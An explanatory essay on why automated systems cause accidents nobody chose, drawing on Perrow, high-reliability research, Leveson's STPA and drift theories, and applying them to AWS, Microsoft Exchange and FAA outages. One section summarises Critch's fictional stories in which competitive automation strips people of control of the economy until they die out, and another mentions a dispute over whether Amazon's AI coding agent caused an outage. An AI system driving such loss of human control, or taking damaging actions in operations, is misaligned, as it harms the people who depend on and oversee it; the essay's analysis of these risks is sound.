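Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and it never settles. The results look random, although nothing in the rule is. Bendor and Hammond offer this as a point of logic and do not claim that any real agency follows such a rule. It also applies to scripts, because an operator can understand every line of a script and still be unable to predict what it will do over an hour of changing load.

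They also show that an organisation can be more reliable than its parts. If n teams work independently on the same component and each has a chance p of finishing on time, the chance that at least one finishes on time is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams with a 50 percent chance each, that chance is 87.5 percent. AWS ran three Enactors for much the same reason. But the formula applies only if the teams are independent, and the Enactors were all changing the same records.

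### Who is responsible for an unchosen action?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could know what it would do and had enough control over it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning in use can predict its later behaviour, so when it does harm, there may be no one who meets the usual conditions for blame.

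A simple script leaves no such gap. Whoever wrote the health-check rule could have worked out that it might remove all ten servers, and whoever approved it could have asked whether it might. The AWS deletion is a harder case because each routine was predictable on its own, but the unlikely combination of them was not. Even so, the DynamoDB team had foreseen part of that combination, namely that an old plan might overwrite a newer one.

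Matthias's argument is strongest for a trained model that restarts machines in response to patterns nobody has described. Krasner's reply can be adapted to that case. Somebody decided to use a model they could not predict, and somebody gave it permission to restart machines. They may not deserve blame for a particular restart, but they can reasonably be held responsible for taking the risk, and the company can pay for the damage.

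In practice, people usually do find someone to blame, often the person nearest to the automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. She argued that this person can absorb the blame even for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The sub-postmasters whom the UK Post Office prosecuted over errors in its accounting software are an extreme example.

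An approval step can create a crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Suppose an administrator approves dozens of an agent's proposals a day, nearly all of them good, and one deletes a database. The log will correctly show that the administrator approved the deletion, but whether they deserve the blame depends on what they could see, how much time they had, and whether they could have undone the deletion. The same question arises in Amazon's dispute over whether a person or its AI coding agent, Kiro, erred in an outage.

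Blame does not always fall on the person most directly involved. The SEC brought its Knight case against the firm, not the technician who missed a server. Nobody was held responsible for the Vandenberg launch, and nobody asked who had been involved. This was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because officers had scheduled the test and a crew had launched it.

### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

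Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, extends the idea of action without a decision-maker beyond single organisations. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he describes processes that tend to play out regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, and the group still arrives.

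Critch's main example is a set of fictional stories in which companies automate until people no longer control the economy and eventually die out. In one version, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks also automate to keep up with the companies. The outcome is the same each time because companies that automate less fall behind. Critch describes this competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the process on course when individual participants change. He avoids calling the process an agent, and he considers his explanation compatible with those that focus on the participants.

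Allison and Critch both explain outcomes that no participant chose, but they differ on what would prevent them. One phone call to Vandenberg could have stopped the missile test. In Critch's stories, a company that refuses to automate only loses business to one that does, so he looks for ways to change the conditions all companies face, such as reducing competitive pressure. The stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence that the economy will behave this way.

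The ten-server website is a small example of the same pattern, if a server counts as a participant. A limit on how many servers can be removed works whichever server falls behind first, while replacing the weakest server may only change which one that is.

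## Are such accidents unavoidable in complex systems?

A limit on removals protects the ten-server website because its engineers can work out in advance how the site might fail. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that nobody can do this for some systems, so serious accidents will eventually happen however hard people try to prevent them. He first published this idea, called normal accident theory, in a 1984 book.

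### Perrow's argument

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail, so designers add backups, buffers and alarms, which handle most single failures well.

In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect one another in unplanned and hidden ways. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way that the designers didn't anticipate and the operators weren't trained for. The combination gets past the safeguards, and the operators can't make sense of what they see. Testing can't rule this out because there are too many combinations. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million sets of three.

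If the system is also tightly coupled, each event quickly forces the next, and the damage spreads before anyone has understood it.

Perrow doubts that better organisation can solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling need to be managed in opposite ways. Complex systems need local discretion, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, but tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. He thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to provide both.

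Charles Perrow calls such accidents system accidents, or "normal" accidents, because they are an inherent property of the system, though they may be very rare. He distinguishes them from component failure accidents, which are far more common and which people could prevent.

Such accidents are unavoidable only when a system is tightly coupled and its parts interact in unexpected ways. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but somebody can usually find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

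### Three Mile Island

In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow recalls developing the theory from a paper about the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He counts four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own.

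A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it was closed. Steam pockets in the cooling system also made the water level look high, so the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, and the reactor overheated. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, add that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges increased the confusion.

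More than half of the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

The case illustrates complexity better than coupling. The operators had two hours, much longer than Knight Capital's 45 minutes, but they misunderstood the plant's condition throughout. The case also can't be used to test Perrow's theory, because he built the theory from it.

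### Where a cloud region belongs

A cloud region with automated failover is complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, though less clearly so than a nuclear plant.

The AWS disruption of October 2025 showed most of the signs of complexity that Perrow lists. Operators had only indirect information, because a failed health check could mean either a broken load balancer or network settings that had arrived late. Many services depended on DynamoDB, so one fault disabled them all. Expired leases formed a feedback loop, and three Enactors changed the same records. The system was also tightly coupled, since the clean-up deleted every address at once and a rule such as "three missed checks" acts in half a minute.

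Failover is harder to classify. It provides a substitute for a failed part, and Perrow counts easy substitution as a sign of loose coupling. But he associates substitutes that designers had to build in, as opposed to those people happen to find, with tight coupling. Failover also removes the pause in which an engineer might have noticed that the original part was fine.

There is also evidence against this classification. Virtual machines that were already running kept working after their servers' leases had expired, and DNS records stay in place when the DNS automation stops. Customers who had prepared could also run their services in another region. This suggests the region is tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to other regions. Perrow allowed for such cases after the year 2000, when many computers failed to handle the new date but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded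 that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, and that his theory suits single systems best.

His most drastic advice was to abandon some systems altogether, but he meant those that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. Most cloud outages do neither, so his milder advice, to simplify systems and decouple their parts, is more relevant here.

### Organisations that seemed to escape

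Researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe three: a Californian electricity company, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

Aircraft carriers surprised the researchers most. Planes take off and land on a short, moving deck, among live weapons and fuel, and many of the crew are about twenty years old. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. No single person knows every task, and few written rules explain how the tasks fit together.

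Rochlin and colleagues attribute the carriers' good performance partly to constant training, which they compare to one huge school. Experienced petty officers move between ships and pass on what they know, while newcomers question the usual way of doing things. When one carrier lost two weeks of preparation to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment were visibly higher.

The Navy also has an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flight operations without asking a superior if they see a serious danger. The Navy does not penalise sailors for being wrong. Sailors make these decisions locally, and their shared training and goals provide the central direction.

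Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew five principles from organisations of this kind. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, list them:

1. Preoccupation with failure, which means looking for potential problems before they cause harm.
2. Reluctance to simplify, which means distrusting an easy explanation.
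3. Sensitivity to operations, which means knowing what is happening on the front line now instead of relying on past experience.
4. Commitment to resilience, which means being able to detect, contain and recover from errors.
5. Deference to expertise, which means that knowledge counts for more than rank in an emergency.

Knight Capital clearly failed on the first principle, since nobody acted on 97 warning emails. Xian and colleagues suggest applying the principles to AI agents, for example by requiring a coding agent to run its code before committing a change. They don't report testing this.

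### Sagan's comparison

The safety record of nuclear weapons seemed to support the optimists, because the United States had kept thousands of them for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Scott Sagan therefore examined the accidents and near misses of those decades and compared them with both theories, in the same book that describes the Vandenberg missile test.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained them better. According to Perrow, Sagan also added two reasons for pessimism that the original theory had underplayed. People in these organisations could understand only part of what was going on, and groups within the organisations had their own interests. As a result, training was often ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew lessons that made things worse. In later work, Sagan argued that backups and safety devices may do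 more harm than good.

Perrow is hardly neutral about a comparison that favoured his own theory. Near misses are also ambiguous evidence, because each one shows both that a dangerous combination arose, as Perrow would expect, and that luck or good practice stopped it. Sagan's evidence that organisations failed to learn counts more heavily against the optimists, because learning is central to their explanation of success.

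### Testing the two theories

Normal accident theory is hard to prove wrong. An accident in a complex, tightly coupled system seems to confirm the theory, but if there is no accident, a defender can say that it has yet to happen or that the system must be more loosely coupled than it looked.

The theory also gives no accident rates. If the yearly chance of a system accident stays the same, an accident becomes almost certain in the long run, however small that chance is. But over 30 years, a yearly chance of 1 percent gives about a 26 percent chance of at least one accident, while a yearly chance of 0.01 percent gives about 0.3 percent. An operator would treat these two systems very differently, although an accident is "inevitable" in both. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" because the wait may be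 far longer than the system's life.

A better test would be to classify many systems before looking at their records, then compare their accident rates. Perrow mentions a similar study, in which Wolf and Berniker measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and says it supports his theory.

The high-reliability group studied few organisations and chose them because they were doing well. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the original research covered subunits that did not necessarily represent their whole organisations. More recently, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory and practice in air traffic control.

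Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, raise a more basic objection, that the systems in the original studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. If Dulac and colleagues are right, these successes support Perrow, because the designers had loosened the coupling he warned about.

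Dulac and colleagues point to design features that anyone can check without knowing the accident record, so their argument differs from the excuse described above, in which a safe system turns out to have been loosely coupled all along. Whether the systems are complex is harder to settle. They quote members of the Berkeley group saying that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", but Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody on a carrier can know every task. The two statements may be compatible, since the first is about technology and the second is about how thousands of people coordinate. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether one counts only the technology or also the coordination.

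The sailor's power to halt operations is also usefully limited. Dulac and colleagues note that low-ranking crew may abort a landing but not order one. This works because the aircraft can usually go round again. A cloud operator doesn't always have an equally safe way to stop, because switching off failover may leave visitors with a broken server.

### Reliable software that does harm

Dulac and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but safety depends on how the components behave together.

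The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed in 1999 even though its legs and software both worked correctly. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal. The software's engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software treated it that way and shut down the engines too early.

AWS's clean-up routine was reliable in the same sense when it deleted DynamoDB's addresses. A fourth Enactor with the same code would not have helped, because backups protect against parts that break at random, not against an instruction that every copy carries out correctly. Conversely, an operator who breaks a rule to prevent an accident is unreliable but safe.

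Dulac and colleagues accept that Perrow identified the right two dangers but think he was too pessimistic, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. They agree that redundancy can make a system less safe. In 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, or separate parts that don't need to interact. And they can limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

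The last point weakens the argument that nobody can prevent serious harm because nobody can foresee every combination. AWS did not need to predict the late network settings to limit how much capacity a failover could remove. Such a limit can make many unforeseen accidents smaller, although accidents can still happen and the limit itself can fail or have side effects. Leveson's method of analysis builds on this idea.

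### Normal accidents in AI

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper on regulating for "normal AI accidents". *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) cites Maas's paper among works warning that the race to deploy first can lead developers to neglect testing.

Bianchi and colleagues classify the AI of that time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products connected several models. They expect future AI to be tightly coupled. They consider modern systems complex partly because developers have removed internal checkpoints. Older translation programs worked in separate steps that engineers could check individually, but a single network now does the whole job.

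They add two properties to Perrow's. The first is availability, meaning that far more people can obtain an AI model than can build a reactor. The second is incompleteness, meaning that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar data. Both seem relevant to automated response, because a small company can give an agent control of its servers in an afternoon, and outages tend to produce unfamiliar data.

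The essay is an argument by analogy and contains no accident rates. It also presents the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as unfolding much as Perrow had described, but Perrow says Chernobyl was not a system accident, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. The essay's placement of AI is also out of date, because an agent that reads telemetry and restarts services without approval is already coupled to the system it repairs.

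One proposed remedy is a confirmation screen that asks the user before the system acts. This loosens the coupling only if the user has the time and information to judge the request. Otherwise, it delays the action without providing a real check.

### Flaws that people already knew about

Some software accidents that resemble those Perrow described have a more ordinary explanation. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. Under the usual "waterfall" approach, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and its operators first try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

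During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost accuracy when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that operators would run the system for so long.

Ding examines three other cases in detail and compares his explanation with the two older ones.

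| Accident | Complexity and coupling | Training and experience | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes* shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 (290 dead) | The system may have automatically changed the airliner's tracking number | The crew had little experience of the system under stress | The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, though an engineer had pressed for this |
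| Patriot batteries shoot down two allied aircraft, 2003 (3 dead) | Nearby radars produced false missile tracks in one case | Inexperienced crews relied too much on the automation | Faulty identification of friendly aircraft had shown up in exercises |
| USS *John S. McCain* hits a tanker, 2017 (10 dead) | Crew could transfer control of each propeller separately, in a crowded waterway | The crew was tired and poorly trained on the system | Designers chose touch screens without consulting the Navy's own specialists |

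Ding finds some truth in all three explanations, but many of the flaws were neither new nor unexpected. He contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The US Air Force planned the flights with software that its developers had built in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the software struggled with the number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

This is good evidence that some accidents people might call normal were preventable. It doesn't refute Perrow, who always said that most accidents are preventable. Ding's evidence also has limits, some of which he states. All his cases are American, and his evidence that the Kabul software worked comes from a single 17-day operation. Perrow complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking places that had the same conditions but no accident. This complaint applies to Ding's evidence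 too, because many waterfall projects presumably never hurt anyone.

Ding's explanation fits the AWS disruption only loosely. The DynamoDB team knew its DNS automation well, and Howard describes engineers weighing its design choices in detail, yet the race condition surprised them. The explanation may fit better when a company buys an AI agent from a vendor that has never run the company's systems.

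### Would more slack be enough?

Adding slack to automation would move it out of Perrow's dangerous quadrant if the slack gave operators enough time to understand a failure. The automation would then resemble Perrow's university, where surprises still happen but people have time to deal with them.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the load balancer for the ten-server website wrongly removes one healthy server every half-minute. If each server normally runs at 85 percent of its capacity, the second removal overloads the rest after one minute. If each runs at 50 percent, the sixth removal overloads the rest after three minutes. The much larger spare capacity adds only two minutes, while the DynamoDB team needed 50 minutes to find the source of its problem.

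If ten servers are running at 50 percent of capacity and the automated system can remove at most two, the other eight can run at 62.5 percent for as long as the operators need. The spare capacity and the limit work much better together than either does alone. But if three servers really have crashed, the limit keeps one of them in service, and some visitors will keep reaching it.

Slack can also reduce or increase complexity. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling produces complex interactions, so separating parts may reduce both coupling and complexity. But an elaborate mechanism for creating slack is one more part that can interact with the others. AWS's rollback pointer let operators revert a bad plan, but then it blocked every good plan. Spare machines add fewer new interactions than extra logic does.

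Some automated responses can't be delayed. A program that disconnects a laptop while ransomware is encrypting its files would be useless if it paused for an hour, so operators can only limit how many machines it may disconnect. Slack also costs money every day, while the accident it prevents may be years away. Perrow observed that competition pushes companies to run risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger", and a cloud company under the same pressure has a reason to fill its spare capacity with paying customers.

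## How do safe rules become unsafe, and can analysis find this beforehand?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she asks which limits on a system's behaviour would have prevented the harm, and why nothing enforced them. She calls these limits safety constraints. One example is a cap on how much capacity a failover may remove.

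### A controller and its process model

Leveson describes a system as a set of controllers acting on processes. A controller can be a program, an operator or a whole company. It takes actions, gets feedback on their effects, and has a process model, which represents the process's current state and how the process will respond. An operator's process model is what they believe about the process, while a program's consists of the values it stores and the assumptions its programmers built in.

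Controllers can also control other controllers. A failover script acts on databases, an on-call engineer can stop or change the script, and managers decide how much time the engineer has to rehearse. Control can be inadequate at any of these levels.

Many accidents happen because a process model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island thought a valve was closed, and much of what they did would have been right if it had been closed.

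### STPA on one failover script

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's procedure for finding unsafe actions before they cause an accident. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They diagram the controllers with their actions and feedback, then ask when each action would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act that way.

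Suppose the ten-server website stores customers' orders on a machine called the primary, and a second machine, the standby, continuously copies them. A failover script checks the primary every ten seconds. After three missed checks, it pauses new orders, shuts the primary off, promotes the standby (lets it accept orders), and ends the pause. The losses to prevent are missing orders and a shop that can't sell anything.

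STPA lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example in this script | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The database has crashed but its machine still answers the checks, so the script never promotes the standby | The script must test the primary by storing a trial order, and promote the standby within a minute of a crash |
| Given when harmful | The standby is ten minutes behind, so promoting it loses ten minutes of orders | The script must not promote a standby that is more than five seconds behind |
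| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The script promotes the standby while the primary still accepts orders, so the two machines record different orders | The script must confirm that the primary has stopped before promoting the standby |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pause in orders ends before the standby is ready, or continues after it is | The pause must last until the standby has stored a trial order, and the script must call an operator after two minutes |

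The last row applies only to actions that take time, such as the pause.

Analysts then look for reasons the script might promote the standby while the primary is healthy. One is that the script's process model contains only the number of missed checks. A second checker in another building could often show whether the primary had crashed or a cable had broken.

The constraints can conflict. If the primary crashes while the standby is ten minutes behind, one constraint requires a promotion and another forbids it. Somebody has to decide whether the company would rather lose ten minutes of orders or stop selling until engineers have recovered them. STPA raises this question before an outage instead of during one. The constraint on the order of steps can also be hard to meet, because a primary that nobody can reach can't confirm that it has stopped. The script needs another way to stop it, such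 as a remote power switch.

STPA avoids some of the explosion of combinations that Perrow worried about, since analysts of a system with 1,000 control actions have only 4,000 questions to answer. But this count makes STPA look better than it is, because a question like "when would this action do harm?" can have many answers, and analysts find only the ones they think of.

### Would STPA have caught the colliding routines?

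STPA would probably have caught the central hazard in the AWS disruption of October 2025, when one routine put an outdated DNS plan into force and another deleted it. Deleting a plan is harmful if it is in force, so the first constraint is never to delete a plan in force. That constraint would have kept DynamoDB's addresses in place even if nobody had foreseen that an Enactor might fall behind. STPA's question about timing leads to a second constraint, that an Enactor must check a plan's age immediately before each change.

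But what the analysis finds depends heavily on how the diagram is drawn. The three Enactors did the same job, so an analyst might reasonably draw them as one box, and the diagram would then show no second controller to conflict with the first. An analyst might also leave out the clean-up as housekeeping.

STPA would not have produced the exact sequence of steps, which a formal model is better at finding. It also gives no probabilities, so a team with 200 constraints still has to decide which to enforce first, and the DynamoDB team had already judged that an old plan overwriting a newer one would do little harm.

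The failed recovery is a harder case. STPA would flag "no new plan applied while the endpoint has no addresses" as unsafe, but to find the cause, someone would have to ask what the code does when there is no previous plan to record. An ordinary software test might find it sooner. All of this analysis is also much easier after reading Amazon's account, so a fair trial would give the 2025 design to analysts who had never heard of the outage.

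### When the surroundings change

STPA tests a design against the conditions that analysts know about, and those conditions change. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019.

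The text of an automated playbook can stay the same while its surroundings change. Jens Rasmussen, Diane Vaughan and Scott Snook each offer an explanation of why people fail to notice such changes or come to accept them. All three wrote about people at work, but their ideas also apply to the failover script.

### Rasmussen and the pressure to save

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond them, the organisation runs out of money, staff have more work than they can bear, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to do things. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary, which is harder to see than the other two.

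Backups make that boundary even harder to see, because crossing it often has no immediate effect. Rasmussen also pointed out that one team's boundary depends on what other teams do. A team can safely give up some of its own margin only if the others keep theirs.

When engineers write the failover script, orders use 50 percent of the primary's capacity, and the standby is an identical, idle machine. Orders then grow by 2 percent a month, so after a year they use 63 percent. Meanwhile, the finance department asks why the company is paying for an idle machine, and the engineers sensibly move the sales reports to the standby, where they use 40 percent. A failover would now put a load of 103 percent on the standby, even though nobody has edited the script and the dashboards show two healthy machines, one at 63 percent and the other at 40.

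Workload has a similar effect. The team used to rehearse a failover every month, which took most of a day. As their other work increased, they cut rehearsals to once a quarter and then once a year. A monthly rehearsal would have revealed the overload.

### Vaughan and the warnings that become normal

In January 1986, rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven astronauts. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Vaughan, showed that engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seals. They documented the erosion openly, and it looked more acceptable after each safe flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to count as normal because nothing bad has happened yet.

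Her explanation doesn't require anyone to have broken the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Schedule pressure had also reversed the burden of proof, so engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

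Suppose the website's team enforces the five-second limit on the standby's delay with an alert, because a limit in the script could block an urgently needed failover. On busy evenings the delay begins to reach eight seconds. An engineer investigates, finds that the standby always catches up, and raises the alert limit to ten seconds. After the holiday season the limit is 30 seconds, and a year later it is 60. Each change has a written reason and an approval. The script hasn't changed, but at two orders a second, a failover could now lose 120 orders, up from ten under the original limit.

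Past successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If one failover in 20 goes badly wrong, a team still has a 60 percent chance of seeing ten good ones in a row.

### Snook and the teams that drift apart

In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Snook, a US Army officer and scholar, examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He attributed the shootdown mainly to what he called practical drift, in which what people do locally slowly departs from what the written procedure requires.

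The helicopter crews, for example, had got used to staying on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Habits like this suited each group's daily work and caused no trouble while the groups rarely depended on each other. But on the day their paths crossed, each group wrongly expected the others to be following the written rules.

The written procedure for the failover script tells network engineers to switch the script off before they work on the link between it and the primary. Most of their jobs interrupt the link for about ten seconds, which is too short for three missed checks, so they gradually stop switching it off. Then the company buys new network equipment that takes a minute to restart. During the next job, the script counts three missed checks, shuts off a healthy primary through its remote power switch, and promotes the standby. The database engineers could not have found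 the problem by reading their script, and skipping the step had been harmless on the old equipment.

In all three accounts, people's practice moves away from a standard. A script keeps doing what its text specifies, so here the conditions around it change instead. This is harder to notice in one respect, because a reviewer who opens the script's edit history will find no edits and may well take that as a sign of stability.

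### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Perrow complained that every organisation is always making small changes, and accident investigators pick out the few that came before a disaster. This is also a fair criticism of these theories. Barkett and colleagues concede much of it, writing that the full evidence for drift exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict.

The objection is strong against the claim that an organisation is drifting towards an accident, because nobody knows beforehand what the accident will be. It is much weaker against the claim that a particular assumption no longer holds. An engineer can add 63 and 40 today and see that the standby can't carry the full load, even if a failover never happens. Leveson therefore advises engineers to record the assumptions behind their safety constraints and keep checking them. For the failover script, a program could compare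 the combined load with the standby's capacity every week.

A company can only track assumptions that somebody wrote down, and tracking them produces many warnings that aren't followed by an outage. Suppose a company tracks 200 assumptions, 20 are broken at any given time, and one of those 20 causes an outage each year. Each broken assumption then has about a 5 percent chance of causing an outage that year. A manager who ignores a warning will usually be right, which is the kind of experience that makes warnings seem normal.

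To test the idea without hindsight, researchers could record the assumptions behind several hundred playbooks, check them every month, and see whether playbooks whose assumptions no longer hold later cause more outages than the rest.

### Exchange Online on 12 November 2026

In November 2026, outages hit email, air traffic control, banks and a US intelligence agency within a week. Some politicians and commentators suspected that they were all caused by hurried software updates to fix security holes found by AI. The two outages with the most detailed public explanations had other causes.

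Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure of Exchange Online, its email service, to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that handle incoming connections. Under heavy load, the defect made a server stop responding. This happened when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its daily peak. According to the report, the service would normally have coped with all three conditions together.

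Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* gives further details from Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. The defect came from a fix that began rolling out in July and had been in place worldwide for more than three months. Load tests had not revealed it because they focused on weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

Automated rerouting then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, software moved its users to healthy servers. Lamanna said this happens often and normally keeps the service running. But with 14 percent of capacity out of use, the remaining servers each had to carry about 16 percent more load. As more servers failed, the load on the rest grew, and at the worst point more than 80 percent were unresponsive. Safeguards meant to keep parts of the gateway separate failed because of another problem.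 Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. AWS's lease manager got stuck in the same kind of loop.

The engineers' process model was also wrong for a while. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that Microsoft did not determine until 19:20 UTC that the problem was missing servers, not a traffic spike. That was about three hours after the outage began, judging by Lamanna's timeline.

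Analysts using STPA could have found the danger in the rerouting without knowing about the defect. Moving users to a server that has no room for them is harmful, so one constraint is that the software must not load a server beyond a tested limit. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that Microsoft now plans to change how it distributes traffic so that failures can't cascade, and to make its failure zones smaller. The analysts would probably not have found the defect itself. Someone could have checked from July onwards whether the test machines resembled the newest servers, but only if they had recognized that the tests assumed this.

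The case fits the general pattern of a rule becoming unsafe as its surroundings change. The rerouting rule had worked well until the July fix, the newer machines and the Teams traffic combined. The case gives less support to the specific theories of drift, since the published accounts don't describe staff cutting margins to save money or getting used to warnings.

### The FAA on 13 November

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted flight departures nationwide. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that at about 3:30 PM Eastern time, 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds made older equipment unstable. Radio and radar feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes over long distances. The network stabilised after the contractor L3Harris blocked two sites, in Arkansas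 and Texas, and traffic resumed at 8:15 PM.

Workers in Arkansas had been replacing an old copper connection with fibre. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that crews had done the same work "thousands of times" without this problem. If 3,000 similar jobs went well, an engineer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. But that estimate covers only jobs like the earlier ones, and this job apparently combined equipment in a new way. L3Harris found that two types of router were incompatible and that the move to fibre had made the problem worse, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*.

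Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) said its device at the site performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). If so, this could be the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which no component is broken. However, HPE and L3Harris both have an interest in how the disruption is explained. A component may have been broken after all, since the head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that the new router had been installed on a flawed fibre line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

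### Hurried patches at the NSA and the banks

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked other outages to badly installed patches, naming a communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) and "banking outages" (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had disruptions that week.

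The evidence of a link to AI is stronger for the NSA than for the banks. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA had been patching a flaw that people discovered with heavy help from AI. The NSA's official statement mentioned only routine maintenance. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its own hardware. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that Senator Mark Warner called his assessment preliminary. He did not extend that assessment to air traffic control, where he saw no evidence of a link to AI, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors* (2026).

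Companies are under pressure to patch quickly. Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security firm Qualys in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). In the same article, a security executive says emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without the full cycle of tests. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with flaws found by one AI model, Forlini reports.

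People approved these patches, according to outside commentators; neither the NSA nor the banks have published how they made the decisions. One of them, the software executive Amit Shah, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". The outages are therefore evidence of the kind of pressure Rasmussen described, with AI finding flaws faster than staff could test the fixes, and not of playbooks acting alone.

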